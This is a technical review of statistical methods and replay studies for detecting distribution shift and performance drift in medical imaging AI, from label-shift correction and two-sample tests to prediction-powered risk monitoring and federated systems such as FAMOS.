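Accuracy on a benchmark can be a poor guide to how a model would perform in a clinic. MedGemma 1.5 classified 64.7% of MRI cases correctly on a test set that its developers had balanced so that half the cases for each condition were positive. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 64.7%, and a hospital used it to look for a condition present in 2% of scanned patients, it would flag 13 of the 20 patients with the condition and 346 of the 980 without it in every 1,000. Fewer than 4% of its flags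 would be correct.

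## What theory says can be inferred without labelled cases

Unlabelled images show the distribution of inputs, P(X), but not how inputs relate to correct answers, P(Y|X). A model's error rate depends on both, so two hospitals could receive identical images, run the same model and have different error rates.

### One set of images, several error rates

Suppose that chest X-rays come in only two kinds, hazy and clear, and that a model flags every hazy one as pneumonia. In the reference period, 10% of patients have pneumonia. X-rays are hazy for 90% of patients with pneumonia and 5% of those without it, so the model has the same 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity as in the earlier example. Now suppose the share of hazy images rises from 13.5% to 30.5%.

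An outbreak could explain the rise. More patients would have pneumonia, but the disease would look the same as before, which is a prevalence shift. The rise could also be a covariate shift, for example if a new clinic is referring more patients with hazy X-rays, but two-thirds of patients with hazy X-rays still have pneumonia.

| Per 1,000 patients | Reference period | New period, prevalence shift | New period, covariate shift |
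|---|---|---|---|
| Hazy images, all flagged | 135 | 305 | 305 |
| Patients with pneumonia | 100 | 300 | 211 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 30 | 8 |
| False flags | 45 | 35 | 102 |
| Error rate | 5.5% | 6.5% | 11.0% |

The images in the last two columns are the same, so no analysis of them can show which column is correct. It is also possible that wildfire smoke caused all the extra haze and pneumonia stayed at 100 cases, in which case 215 flags would be false and the error rate would be 22.5%.

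Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) that old labelled data and new unlabelled data determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if some assumption about the shift leaves a single possible P(Y|X). No method of estimating accuracy can therefore work for every kind of shift. This limit also applies to methods based on the model's own confidence, such as the one the paper introduces.

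A pure concept shift is the extreme case, because P(X) does not change. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested a label-free monitor on ten tabular datasets by changing the relation between inputs and answers. On nine of them, accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, while the monitor's AUC for detecting the shift stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) simulated the same kind of change in two domains, and none of its label-free measures changed. Neither experiment used medical images, but the limit is mathematical and applies to any kind of data.

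### What each assumption permits

Under covariate shift, a hospital can estimate the new error rate by reweighting its old labelled cases. Each case gets the weight

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x),

and the estimate is the weighted share of old cases that the model got wrong. In the example, hazy images get a weight of 305/135 = 2.26, which turns 45 false flags into 102. Clear images get 695/865 = 0.80, which turns 10 missed cases into 8. Under prevalence shift the weight depends on the correct answer instead:

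w(y) = P_new(y) / P_old(y).

Each patient with pneumonia now has a weight of 3 (30%/10%) and each patient without it a weight of 0.78 (70%/90%), which gives 30 missed cases and 35 false flags. In a similar example, Garg and colleagues show that no method can be right under both assumptions.

The covariate-shift weights also require that every kind of new image occurs in the old data. A scanner whose images look unlike any earlier ones breaks this condition, and reweighting the old data can't correct for it. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) proves that an estimate is also possible when the labels and a few input features change together, but unlabelled images can't fully confirm that the data changed this way either.

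The prevalence-shift weights require the new prevalence, which a hospital can estimate without labels. If the appearance of each class stays fixed, so do sensitivity and specificity, and

share flagged = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence).

Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If 30.5% of images are flagged, the estimated prevalence is 0.255/0.85, or 30%. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, gave the calculation for any number of classes and proved that the estimate approaches the true prevalence as the old and new samples grow. The result holds even if the model is biased or badly calibrated, as long as its outputs distinguish the classes and the old data include every class.

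The estimate is unreliable when a condition is rare. If a model flags 67 of 1,000 patients, the formula gives a prevalence of 2%, plus or minus about 1.8 percentage points from chance variation in the number of flags alone. If the true specificity is 94% instead of the assumed 95%, the same 67 flags imply a prevalence of 0.8%. The formula also assumes that sensitivity is still 90%, so it would not reveal the fall to 22% that produces the same 67 flags in the earlier example.

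Lipton and colleagues argue that the prevalence-shift assumption suits diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms. The assumption is reasonable for an influenza season, but less safe when a tool moves from a cancer clinic to a screening programme, where tumours are rarer and usually smaller, so positive cases also look different.

### Correcting probabilities for a new prevalence

With an estimate of the new prevalence, a hospital can apply the correction that earlier turned an outdated 67% into 27%. To write it for any case, let p be the probability the model gives, π_old the prevalence in its training data and π_new the prevalence now. The corrected probability is

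p′ = p(π_new/π_old) / [p(π_new/π_old) + (1 − p)(1 − π_new)/(1 − π_old)].

In the outbreak above, an X-ray that the model scores at 30% should now score 62%. A department that acts on scores over 50% would wrongly leave that patient out if it used the uncorrected score.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, combined this formula with a way to estimate the prevalence. Their procedure starts with the old prevalence, corrects each new case's probability, takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the new prevalence, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. They tested it on artificial data with a classifier trained on equal numbers of two classes. When the true share of one class was 10%, their procedure estimated 14.7% and the calculation from flags estimated 18.1%. Correcting the probabilities with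 their procedure raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, and using the true share would have raised it to 94.0%. An estimate that is nearly half too high can therefore still improve decisions, though a hospital shouldn't report it as the disease rate.

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) and its journal version, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), cover 30 medical image classification tasks. They report that ignoring a change in prevalence could severely damage calibration, the choice of decision threshold and the estimate of performance. The journal version also estimated prevalence accurately from the data and used the estimates to adjust classifiers without new labelled cases. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which covers software for detecting early oesophageal cancer,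 identifies the same three steps as the ones where handling prevalence matters most.

### Testing whether the images have changed

A two-sample test compares new cases with the reference set and measures how surprising their difference would be if both came from the same distribution. An X-ray can contain hundreds of thousands of pixels, so monitoring software usually compresses each image into a few numbers first. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared several ways to do this on handwritten digits and small everyday photographs, which they altered by adding noise, removing classes and making other changes. They detected the changes best when they used the outputs of a classifier already trained to label the images.

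The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test handles one number at a time, such as the model's score for pneumonia. Let F_old(z) be the share of reference cases that score z or less, and F_new(z) the same share for new cases. The test measures the largest gap between the two curves,

D = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|.

Suppose the gap is widest at a score of 0.2, where 80% of reference cases and 68% of new cases score lower, so D is 0.12. With 500 images in each group, chance produces a gap above 0.086 only about 5% of the time, so the test raises an alarm. With 200 in each group, the cut-off is 0.136, and the same gap doesn't raise an alarm. If the software tracks 32 numbers per image, each number needs a stricter cut-off, so Rabanser and colleagues divide the 5% by the number of tests. Testing each number separately can miss a change in how the numbers vary together.

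Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the numbers at once. It relies on a kernel k, a function that gives a value near 1 for two similar images and near 0 for two very different ones. The statistic is

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new).

If both groups come from the same distribution, a new image resembles an old one as much as two old images resemble each other, and the terms cancel on average. If the average similarity is 0.60 and 0.62 within the two groups and 0.55 between them, the result is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12. To judge whether 0.12 is large, the software shuffles the "old" and "new" tags many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a value at least as high. The test needs a suitable kernel, and the computation grows with the square of the number of images, so Rabanser and colleagues ran it on at most 1,000 new images.

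The third common test trains a classifier to tell old images from new ones. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes a procedure that tags equal numbers of old and new cases 0 and 1, shuffles them, trains the classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the rest. If nothing has changed, accuracy stays near 50%. An accuracy of at least 56% on 400 held-out images would occur by chance about 1% of the time. The test also ranks the images, so a radiologist can look at those the classifier considers most typical of the new data. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling those images and checking the diagnostic model on them, as a rough test of whether the change is harmful.

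Such a check is necessary because none of the three tests measures harm. A new text stamp in the corner of every X-ray would let the classifier reach nearly 100% accuracy, even if the diagnostic model ignored the stamp, as it might. Large samples make this worse because the tests then detect very small differences. With 50,000 images in each group, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detects a gap of less than one percentage point. Rabanser and colleagues note that real data shift constantly and often harmlessly, and Guan and colleagues find that most research detects shifts without assessing their effect on performance.

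### False alarms from repeated testing

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If a hospital runs it every week and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%.

With ten signals tested weekly, the hospital should expect about 26 false alarms a year. The tests all use the same reference set, so they are not fully independent. If that set is unusual, false alarms will tend to recur week after week and look like confirmation of a real change.

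One remedy is to divide a fixed false-alarm probability among all the tests. A hospital could test at a significance level of 5%/(t(t + 1)) in week t, which is 2.5% in the first week and 0.83% in the second. The levels never add up to more than 5%, so the chance of any false alarm stays below that however long the monitoring lasts. But by week 52 the level is 0.002%, and only a drastic change would trigger an alarm. For hospitals with many monitors, Dolin and colleagues suggest procedures that limit the expected share of alarms that are false, a looser but more practical standard.

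Sequential methods avoid much of this loss by accumulating evidence from week to week. They compute a confidence sequence, a range for the quantity of interest, and update it with each batch of cases. The range is wide enough that, with a chosen probability, it contains the true value at every point in time, so staff can check the results as often as they like.

Podkopaev and Ramdas applied this idea to a model's error rate in 2022. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, describe the method as follows. The hospital chooses a loss between 0 and 1 for each case, for example 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. From labelled reference cases it computes an upper bound, U, on the original average loss. From labelled new cases it computes a lower bound, L, on the average loss since monitoring began. It raises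 an alarm when

L > U + tolerance.

The two bounds have error probabilities δ₁ and δ₂, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ₁ + δ₂.

The bounds make the method conservative. With 1,000 labelled reference cases and δ₁ = 5%, the simplest version of U adds √(ln(1/0.05)/2,000), or 3.9 percentage points, to the observed error rate. A model with an observed error rate of 5.5% would have a U of 9.4%, and with a tolerance of 3 points the alarm would sound only once L passed 12.4%. Tighter formulas reduce the 3.9-point margin.

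Averaging over the whole period also slows detection. If a model's error rate were 6% for 100 weeks and then rose to 16%, the average since the start would take another 43 weeks to pass 9%, even if every case had a label. Zhang and colleagues chose this measure to detect lasting degradation, and they mention other methods that track the current error rate. A hospital could also restart the average periodically, but each restart would bring a new chance of a false alarm.

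### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

Podkopaev and Ramdas's method uses only labelled cases, which are scarce. Prediction-powered risk monitoring (PPRM), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, adds many unlabelled cases that a second model, the checker, has judged. The checker answers each case itself, and any disagreement with the deployed model counts as an apparent error. The small labelled sample then corrects for the checker's mistakes:

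estimate = checker's error rate on unlabelled cases + (true error rate − checker's error rate) on labelled cases.

Suppose the checker flags 6% of the unlabelled cases as errors. In the labelled sample, it flags only 5%, but the true error rate is 8%. The estimated error rate is then 6% + (8% − 5%) = 9%. This is higher than 8% because the checker flagged a smaller share of the labelled cases than of the unlabelled ones, which suggests that the labelled cases were slightly easier than usual.

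The estimate is correct on average even with a poor checker, because the checker's bias appears in both samples and cancels. But a poor checker adds noise, so PPRM multiplies both of the checker's error rates by a weight η, which it sets from earlier data. A weight of 0 ignores the checker, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above.

The checker's benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between the errors it finds and the true ones. The variance formula in the paper implies that, with the best weight, n labelled and N unlabelled cases are together as informative as n/(1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)) labelled cases alone. For example, 100 labelled and 1,500 unlabelled cases are equivalent to about 185 labelled cases if ρ is 0.7, but only about 109 if ρ is 0.3. Detection speed improves even less, because the corrected estimate can range more widely than an ordinary error rate and so needs wider bounds.

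The experiments gave the method one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each step, and allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 25%.

| Experiment | Error rate passes the limit | PPRM alarm | Labelled cases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs with increasing noise | Step 600 | Step 760 | Step 800 |
| Question answering with harder questions | Step 280 | Step 500 | Step 530 |

A method with no labels never raised an alarm in the photograph experiment. PPRM was consistently slightly faster than labels alone. In the question-answering experiment, it needed about 220 labels after the limit was passed, compared with 250 for labels alone. At one expert review a day, collecting 220 labels would take over seven months. With the adaptive weight, the alarm came at step 509 on average with the weakest checker and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1.

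Zhang and colleagues also monitored MedGemma 4B, compressed to four bits per weight, using a general model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as the checker. The stream began with medical questions and gradually mixed in questions from another field. The results were consistent with the other experiments, which shows that the method can work with a medical model. However, they are weak evidence about medical images, because the question sets that the paper names for this task are text benchmarks. A radiology tool is also more likely to face a new scanner than a slow influx of non-medical questions.

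Zhang and colleagues call the false-alarm guarantee assumption-free, meaning that it holds for any kind of shift and any checker, but it still has conditions. Each batch needs at least one labelled case, and the labelled cases must be a random sample of the same stream as the unlabelled ones, so a hospital can't use only the cases that a radiologist disputed. Several images from one patient don't count as independent cases. The hospital must set η before it sees the current batch. The labels must also be correct, and *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) warns that when language models extract labels from reports, errors in those labels distort the measured performance.

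The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the monitor will detect every harmful change. Detection depends heavily on the choice of loss. At 2% prevalence, if the model in the earlier example stopped detecting the disease altogether, its error rate would rise only from 5.1% to 6.9%. A monitor with a tolerance of 3 points would not be expected to raise an alarm for this 1.8-point increase. For rare and serious conditions, a hospital needs a loss that counts missed cases separately, with a much smaller tolerance.

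### How many labels a hospital needs

Missed cases are expensive to count. With n positive cases, the 95% margin of error for sensitivity is about

1.96 × √(sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/n).

For a sensitivity of 90% and 100 positive cases, this gives a margin of error of ±5.9 percentage points. At 2% prevalence, a hospital has to label about 5,000 randomly chosen cases to find 100 positive ones. Halving the margin takes about four times as many labelled cases.

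| Prevalence | Random cases for a margin of 6 points | Random cases for a margin of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5,000 | 19,200 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 3,840 |
| 30% | 330 | 1,280 |

Estimating sensitivity with the same precision for a patient group that makes up a tenth of the population would take about 50,000 random cases at 2% prevalence. Estimating specificity takes far fewer, because nearly every random case is negative. The 5,000 cases would give a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points for specificity.

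Reviewing all the flagged cases and only a sample of the others saves less work than one might hope, because a small sample gives an imprecise estimate of sensitivity. In the example, the model flags 335 of 5,000 patients and misses 10 who have the disease. If reviewers check all 335 flagged cases and a random 1,000 of the other 4,665, they will find about two of the missed patients, but they could easily find none or five, which would put the estimated sensitivity at 100% or 79%. Reviewers can get a better estimate by sampling more heavily among unflagged cases with fairly high scores and weighting the results accordingly, provided that every case has some chance of selection. This helps only if the model gives the patients it misses higher scores than healthy patients, which may stop being true if the model drifts.

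### The case for statistically valid monitoring

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should base monitoring on methods with stated error rates and assumptions. They describe current practice as manual, sporadic and reactive, and cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They want hospitals to treat a change in the data and a fall in performance as separate questions with separate tests. For performance, the starting hypothesis is that the loss since deployment is no more than a margin τ, which clinicians set in advance:

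M_old − M_new ≤ τ,

where M is a measure such as accuracy. The hospital acts if the labelled data contradict this. A further test compares the joint distribution of patient features and correct or incorrect predictions, and can reveal that errors have moved into one patient group while average accuracy stayed the same.

They also consider three alternatives. Models that keep learning from new cases need frequent labels and have no fixed version to audit. Bayesian change-point detection, which updates the probability that a change has occurred, depends on prior assumptions that hospitals can rarely justify, and it estimates when a change happened but not where. Conformal methods, which track how unusual each new case is, assume that the order of cases doesn't matter, which is often false in hospitals.

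The argument for stated error rates is convincing, especially given how many false alarms an uncorrected weekly test produces. But the proposed performance test presumes that the model is fine until the data show otherwise, so with few labels it will usually pass. Suppose a monthly review covers 500 cases, ten of them positive, and the model's sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 70%. A test at the 5% level would raise an alarm only if the model missed at least four of the ten, and the chance of that is 35%. A pass therefore shows little unless the sample is large, although Dolin and colleagues write that the test is useful for demonstrating sustained performance. To demonstrate that, a hospital would have to reverse the hypotheses, presuming that performance has fallen too far and requiring data that rule this out. That takes more labels, which may be why few would choose it.

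### What free text adds

Dolin and colleagues leave generative models out of their framework because monitoring is unsolved even for predictive ones. A contrastive VLM that scores an X-ray for pneumonia fits the framework, but a generative VLM that drafts a report does not fit easily, because several of the tools above need a fixed list of answers. Lipton and colleagues' calculation needs the sensitivity and specificity for each class, and the probability correction needs a model that outputs probabilities. To use these tools, a hospital would first have to convert each draft into a list of findings, which introduces its own errors.

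Two-sample tests can run on free text once software has turned it into numbers, but they detect changes in style as well as content. A supplier's update that replaces "no effusion" with "the pleural spaces are clear" could trigger an alarm, while a change from "left" to "right" in a few reports would barely affect the result.

Sequential monitoring transfers best to vision-language models because it needs only a loss between 0 and 1 for each case. That loss is difficult to define, since one reviewer may count an omitted minor finding as an error and another may not. A change of reviewer could then look like drift. The model's drafts also vary from run to run. A monitor that scores one draft per image can still estimate the average loss correctly, but this variation means it needs more cases to reach the same precision.

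Dolin and colleagues also say that their framework doesn't yet cover feedback loops. A radiologist who edits the model's draft may leave a plausible error in place, and the hospital may later use the signed report as the correct answer. The labelled sample would then show agreement where the model was wrong, and prediction-powered monitoring would underestimate the error rate however many unlabelled cases it used.

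## Simulations of drift with medical image classifiers

A replay study feeds stored images to a model and a monitor as if they were arriving from a hospital, then checks whether the monitor raises an alarm. Some researchers keep the images in date order, so the stream reflects real events such as an epidemic. Others resample the images to create a specific change. Most of these studies used classifiers that detect one condition or a fixed list of findings and cannot read a prompt or write a report, so their results apply only partly to VLMs.

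### Retinal screening and the number of images needed

In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) used 130,486 retinal photographs from California. They trained a model to grade diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes). For each simulated shift, they drew a reference sample from the whole collection and a "new" sample from only one part of it, such as patients who also had other illnesses.

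The researchers compared neural-network versions of three tests described earlier: a classifier that learns to tell old images from new ones, MMD with a learned kernel, and Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the grading model's outputs. The classifier did best overall. The table shows how often the classifier raised an alarm after training on 1,000 images from each period. The last column is the grading model's sensitivity for disease serious enough for referral, which was 66% across all patients.

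| New sample contains only | Alarms with 100 further images | Alarms with 500 further images | Grading model's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other illnesses | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Images of merely adequate quality | 81% | 100% | 66% |
| One ethnic group | 84% | 93% | 54–66% |
| Women | 8% | 4% | 66% |

Alarm rates were a poor guide to harm. For the shift towards women, they were close to the 5% expected from false alarms alone, but rose to 79% with 30,000 training images. Missing this shift would have done little harm, since sensitivity was the same for both sexes. The easiest shift to detect was towards patients with other illnesses. The model caught more of the serious disease in these patients, although it was slightly less accurate at assigning the exact grade.

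Some shifts could harm patients. The model's sensitivity ranged from 50% in Native American patients to 79% in Indian patients, although the lower figure comes from only 261 test images. If a clinic began to serve more patients from a group for which the model has low sensitivity, the model would miss more disease.

The classifier's main disadvantage is delay. A clinic that takes 50 images a day would need 22 days to collect the 1,000 new training images and 100 test images. The tests on the model's outputs need no training on new images, and they also detected the shift in illnesses every time with 100 images. However, they failed to detect a shift to women or to Latin American patients, who were already the majority. A shift to unreadable images was much easier to detect, and the classifier needed only about 150 new images to detect it, including those for training.

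These changes were also extreme, because every image in the new sample came from the chosen group. When Koch and colleagues made the change in image quality milder, all three tests detected it less often.

### Chest X-rays and the arrival of COVID-19

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied a naturally occurring change in data. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Ontario, and a classifier for 14 findings. Their monitor compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier period, using MMD on image features, the classifier's outputs, or both together.

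The AUC, averaged over the findings, stayed relatively stable through the first wave of COVID-19. The combined monitor detected the drift, but with a delay. Kore and colleagues correctly conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift, but a hospital may reasonably care more about performance than about drift.

The stable average is also weak evidence that the classifier was safe. When the researchers simulated a shift in the mix of hospital sites, average scores changed by less than 3%, but scores for some individual findings changed more. The labels came from software that extracts findings from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can affect such software too.

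Kore and colleagues also simulated milder changes than Koch and colleagues did by adding patients of one type to an otherwise ordinary sample. With 4,000 images in each group, the combined monitor detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected increases in inpatients or patients over 65 only when they reached 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. The monitor detected an increase in male patients only at 40% with 4,000 images, and it never raised an alarm with 500. A small department might need months to take 4,000 chest X-rays.

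Drift detection can also show when a labelled sample no longer represents a tool's current patients. Suppose 8% of the tool's alerts are wrong for men and 20% for women, and its patients change from 90% men to 90% women. The share of wrong alerts rises from about 9% to 19%, but a labelled sample that still has nine men for every woman will give an estimate of about 9%.

### Combining metadata, image features and outputs

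CheXstray, a monitoring system that Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022), in *CheXstray*, introduced, combines three sources of information. The metadata stored with each X-ray include the patient's age and sex, the view, the machine and the exposure settings. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images, supplies the image features. The classifier supplies its scores for each finding. CheXstray compares the last 30 days with a reference set on every one of these measures and combines the differences:

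drift score = Σᵢ αᵢ (mᵢ − ζᵢ)/ηᵢ.

Here mᵢ is the current difference on measure i, and ζᵢ and ηᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that difference in normal operation. The weight αᵢ is the strength of the correlation between the measure and the classifier's AUC in earlier labelled data. A change in the X-ray view therefore gets more weight if similar changes have accompanied worse performance. CheXstray reverses the sign, so a falling score means more drift.

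Soin and colleagues replayed a year of X-rays from a Spanish hospital and inserted failures. When they let side views through to a classifier trained on frontal ones, its AUC fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85, and the score fell to −4. With side views alone, the AUC was about 0.75 and the score about −8. When they added three children's X-rays for every adult one, the score fell much more sharply than the AUC. They still consider an alarm appropriate in that case, because regulators rarely clear such tools for children.

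In another test, the researchers replaced the incoming X-rays with cases that the classifier had scored badly. The weighted score closely followed the fall in AUC, while a simple average of the measures barely separated mild from severe failures. However, the researchers had set the weights using validation data to which they had added badly scored cases chosen in a similar way, so the result provides little evidence about kinds of failure that the weights were not tuned on.

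*Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues, 2024) tested a later version, MMC+, on a real change by replaying 90,581 chest X-ray studies from Massachusetts General Hospital, covering July 2019 to June 2021. Unlike in Ontario, performance on several findings clearly changed during the pandemic. The AUC for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) dropped and stayed low, while the AUC for lung opacity improved. The drop was likely due to a change in how the X-rays were taken. According to the metadata, the share taken with the beam passing from front to back, which makes the heart look larger, rose from under 20% to over 40%.

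MMC+ measures the size of a change instead of its statistical significance. Merkow and colleagues found that monitors based on p-values repeatedly raised alarms when nothing substantial had changed. With their own alarm threshold, they counted no false alarms in the 234 monitoring windows before Massachusetts declared an emergency. However, the windows were 30 days long and started one day apart, so they amount to about eight separate months, some of which also supplied the baseline.

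When the MMC+ score was below the threshold, the AUC for cardiomegaly stayed within its normal range in 71% of windows, compared with 5% when the score was above it. For pleural effusion, the figures were 100% and 89%. A score above the threshold was therefore a good reason to check the classifier, but it did not show which findings had become unreliable.

The researchers also showed that replacing the reference set with data from late 2020 returned the score to normal. They recommend doing this only after an audit and any necessary repairs. Without those steps, the hospital would have silenced the alarm while the classifier was still worse at detecting enlarged hearts.

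### Alarms from images and alarms from outputs

The data a monitor tracks determine which changes it can detect. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* by resampling X-rays, mammograms and retinal images. Monitoring the classifier's outputs worked best for detecting changes in prevalence. But when the mammography scanner changed, this method raised an alarm only 25% of the time with 250 new examinations, while monitors using trained image encoders did so at least 80% of the time.

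Their method uses both sources to identify the type of shift. It estimates the new prevalence, resamples the reference set to match, and repeats the tests. If the difference in image features disappears, the method attributes the shift to prevalence. If it remains, the images have changed. The method worked well in their simulations, but it covers only these two types of shift and mixtures of them, so it would not identify a revised diagnostic definition.

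Sensitive image monitors can also raise alarms about changes that have no effect on the model. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) applied 30 artificial changes, such as blur and rotation, to X-rays for two classifiers. An image-feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and an output monitor in 52%. The researchers then altered the features in directions that could not affect the classifier's outputs. The feature monitor raised an alarm all six times, and the output monitor never did.

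However, output monitors did not always predict harm better than image features. The average change in the classifiers' probabilities best predicted worse probability estimates, but in an exploratory comparison, image features better predicted a fall in AUC. Both classifiers also fell short of the minimum AUC of 0.75 that the researchers had set in advance. Two better classifiers showed the same mismatch between detectable and harmful changes, which makes the main result more convincing.

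### FAMOS: monitoring without pooling patient data

The Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS) is software from the British company Newton's Tree for monitoring other suppliers' AI products. It was a case study in AI Airlock, a pilot programme run by the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA. The MHRA's *Exploring AI in healthcare* (2025) describes the purpose of FAMOS as identifying performance variations and safety issues in real time. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026), Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, some of whom work for Newton's Tree, tested its feasibility at two large NHS organisations.

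Each hospital runs FAMOS and the AI products on its own network. X-rays, AI outputs and readers' decisions stay there, and the central dashboard receives only aggregated results that do not identify patients. Hospitals, suppliers and regulators could therefore compare trends across sites without pooling records. In the study, FAMOS processed 898 stored X-rays at one site and 564 at the other with two commercial AI products. Results reached the dashboard in 20 seconds on average.

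Luis and colleagues ran the stored X-rays through the system unaltered, without simulating any failures. The study therefore has no known start of drift, so nobody can calculate a detection rate or tell which of the system's alarms were false.

The input monitor turned each X-ray into a list of numbers and flagged images that were far from the average. It flagged 78 of the 898 images, or 8.7%, but the researchers had set the cut-off so that slightly fewer than 10% would exceed it. They derived the cut-off from the same 898 images, so the analysis identified unusual images but did not test for change over time. Luis and colleagues report that 90% of the flagged images had real quality problems, but their breakdown covers only 66 images, or 85% of those flagged. Of these 66, 43 had problems such as poor positioning, 16 showed implants or devices and 12 had artefacts, with some overlap. The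 researchers give no comparable count for the unflagged images, so it is unclear how much better the monitor did than random selection.

The output monitor checked whether each product reported a finding more or less often than expected for patients of the same age and sex. It used a cumulative sum chart, which adds a score for every case. If p is the expected probability of a positive output and R is the change in odds that the chart looks for, the standard scores are

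ln[R/(1 − p + Rp)] for a positive output and ln[1/(1 − p + Rp)] for a negative one.

With p at 10% and R at 2, a positive output adds 0.60 to the total and a negative one subtracts 0.10. The total tends to fall while 10% of outputs are positive, and tends to rise if the odds of a positive output double, which raises the share to 18%. Another chart, with R at 0.5, is used to detect findings that have become less frequent. The researchers used 5,000 simulated runs to set each alarm limit so that a chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm.

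Four charts raised alarms. One product reported a type of lung opacity more often than expected, and two abnormalities of the aorta less often. The other reported masses in the centre of the chest more often. Luis and colleagues did not correct for the number of charts and acknowledge that some alarms may be due to chance. If the two products reported 40 findings between them, for example, there would be 80 charts, and about four would raise alarms even without drift. A change in the patients that age and sex do not capture could also trigger an alarm.

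The third monitor tracked whether readers agreed with the AI. Four readers at each site reviewed 180 X-rays over ten sessions in three months, and accepted or rejected the AI's full list of findings for each X-ray. Agreement was steady at one site. At the other, the fitted trend rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth (p = 0.020), although no individual reader crossed an alarm limit. The readers might have been trusting the AI too much or learning when it was right, but the study had no correct answers to show which explanation was right.

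Input and output results are available for only one site. The platform deleted raw data after 30 days, and the researchers extracted the other site's data too late. Losing such data is a serious problem for a federated system, because the central team holds no copy of the cases behind an alarm. Hospitals that use a federated system need to keep those cases long enough to investigate the alarm.

The study shows that this kind of software can run inside hospital networks and deliver results quickly. Luis and colleagues describe FAMOS as a possible early-warning system, but did not test whether it would give a warning when a product failed.

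### Strengths and limits of replay

When researchers insert a change themselves, they know when it began and can measure how long a monitor takes to detect it. They can also repeat the simulation many times, which a hospital could not do with a real scanner replacement. Roschewitz and colleagues sampled each scenario 200 times. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) compares five ways of organising monitoring across several sites, with drift inserted at random but known points.

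Results are less certain for real events, where researchers must choose when the drift began. When Merkow and colleagues used the declaration of emergency as the start, MMC+ missed 27 windows and raised no false alarms. When they moved the start 30 days later, the same monitor behaviour counted as no missed windows and three false alarms.

The drawback of an inserted change is that the researcher chooses it. In the breast cancer simulation, the software drew the drifting values at random from a range based on the original data. Replacing a real scanner might alter the images, the mix of patients and the radiologists' habits at the same time. Merkow and colleagues call synthetic drift contrived for this reason. Researchers may also unintentionally choose changes that suit their own monitor.

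No clinician reacts to an alarm in these studies. In a working hospital, staff might switch the tool off, retake the images or, after several false alarms, start ignoring it. Each response would affect patients and the data the monitor receives next. FAMOS included readers, but they reviewed stored cases, and the researchers did not evaluate any corrective action.

MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* concludes that controlled testing alone does not sufficiently replicate real-world performance. Replay is still useful for rejecting weak monitors. If a monitor misses a large, sudden change in a replay, there is little reason to expect it to find a gradual one in a hospital. Success in a replay is much weaker evidence that a monitor will work in a hospital, especially if the same researchers designed both the monitor and the change.

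### What carries over to vision-language models

The results for image monitors carry over best to VLMs, because these monitors don't depend on what the model does with the image. A hospital could use the same test for a new scanner whether the X-rays go to a classifier or a VLM, and would need a similar number of images. The test should use a separate, fixed encoder. Merkow and colleagues point out that changing the encoder invalidates every earlier comparison. A monitor that relied on the VLM's own encoder would have this problem whenever the supplier updated the model.

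Output monitors can be applied directly to contrastive VLMs. For generative VLMs, they would have to work on findings extracted from free text, which none of these studies tested. The gap between detectable and harmful changes is probably also harder to assess for a generative VLM, which can answer many different questions about one image. Slight blur might not affect whether it reports a large effusion but could make it miss a small fracture.

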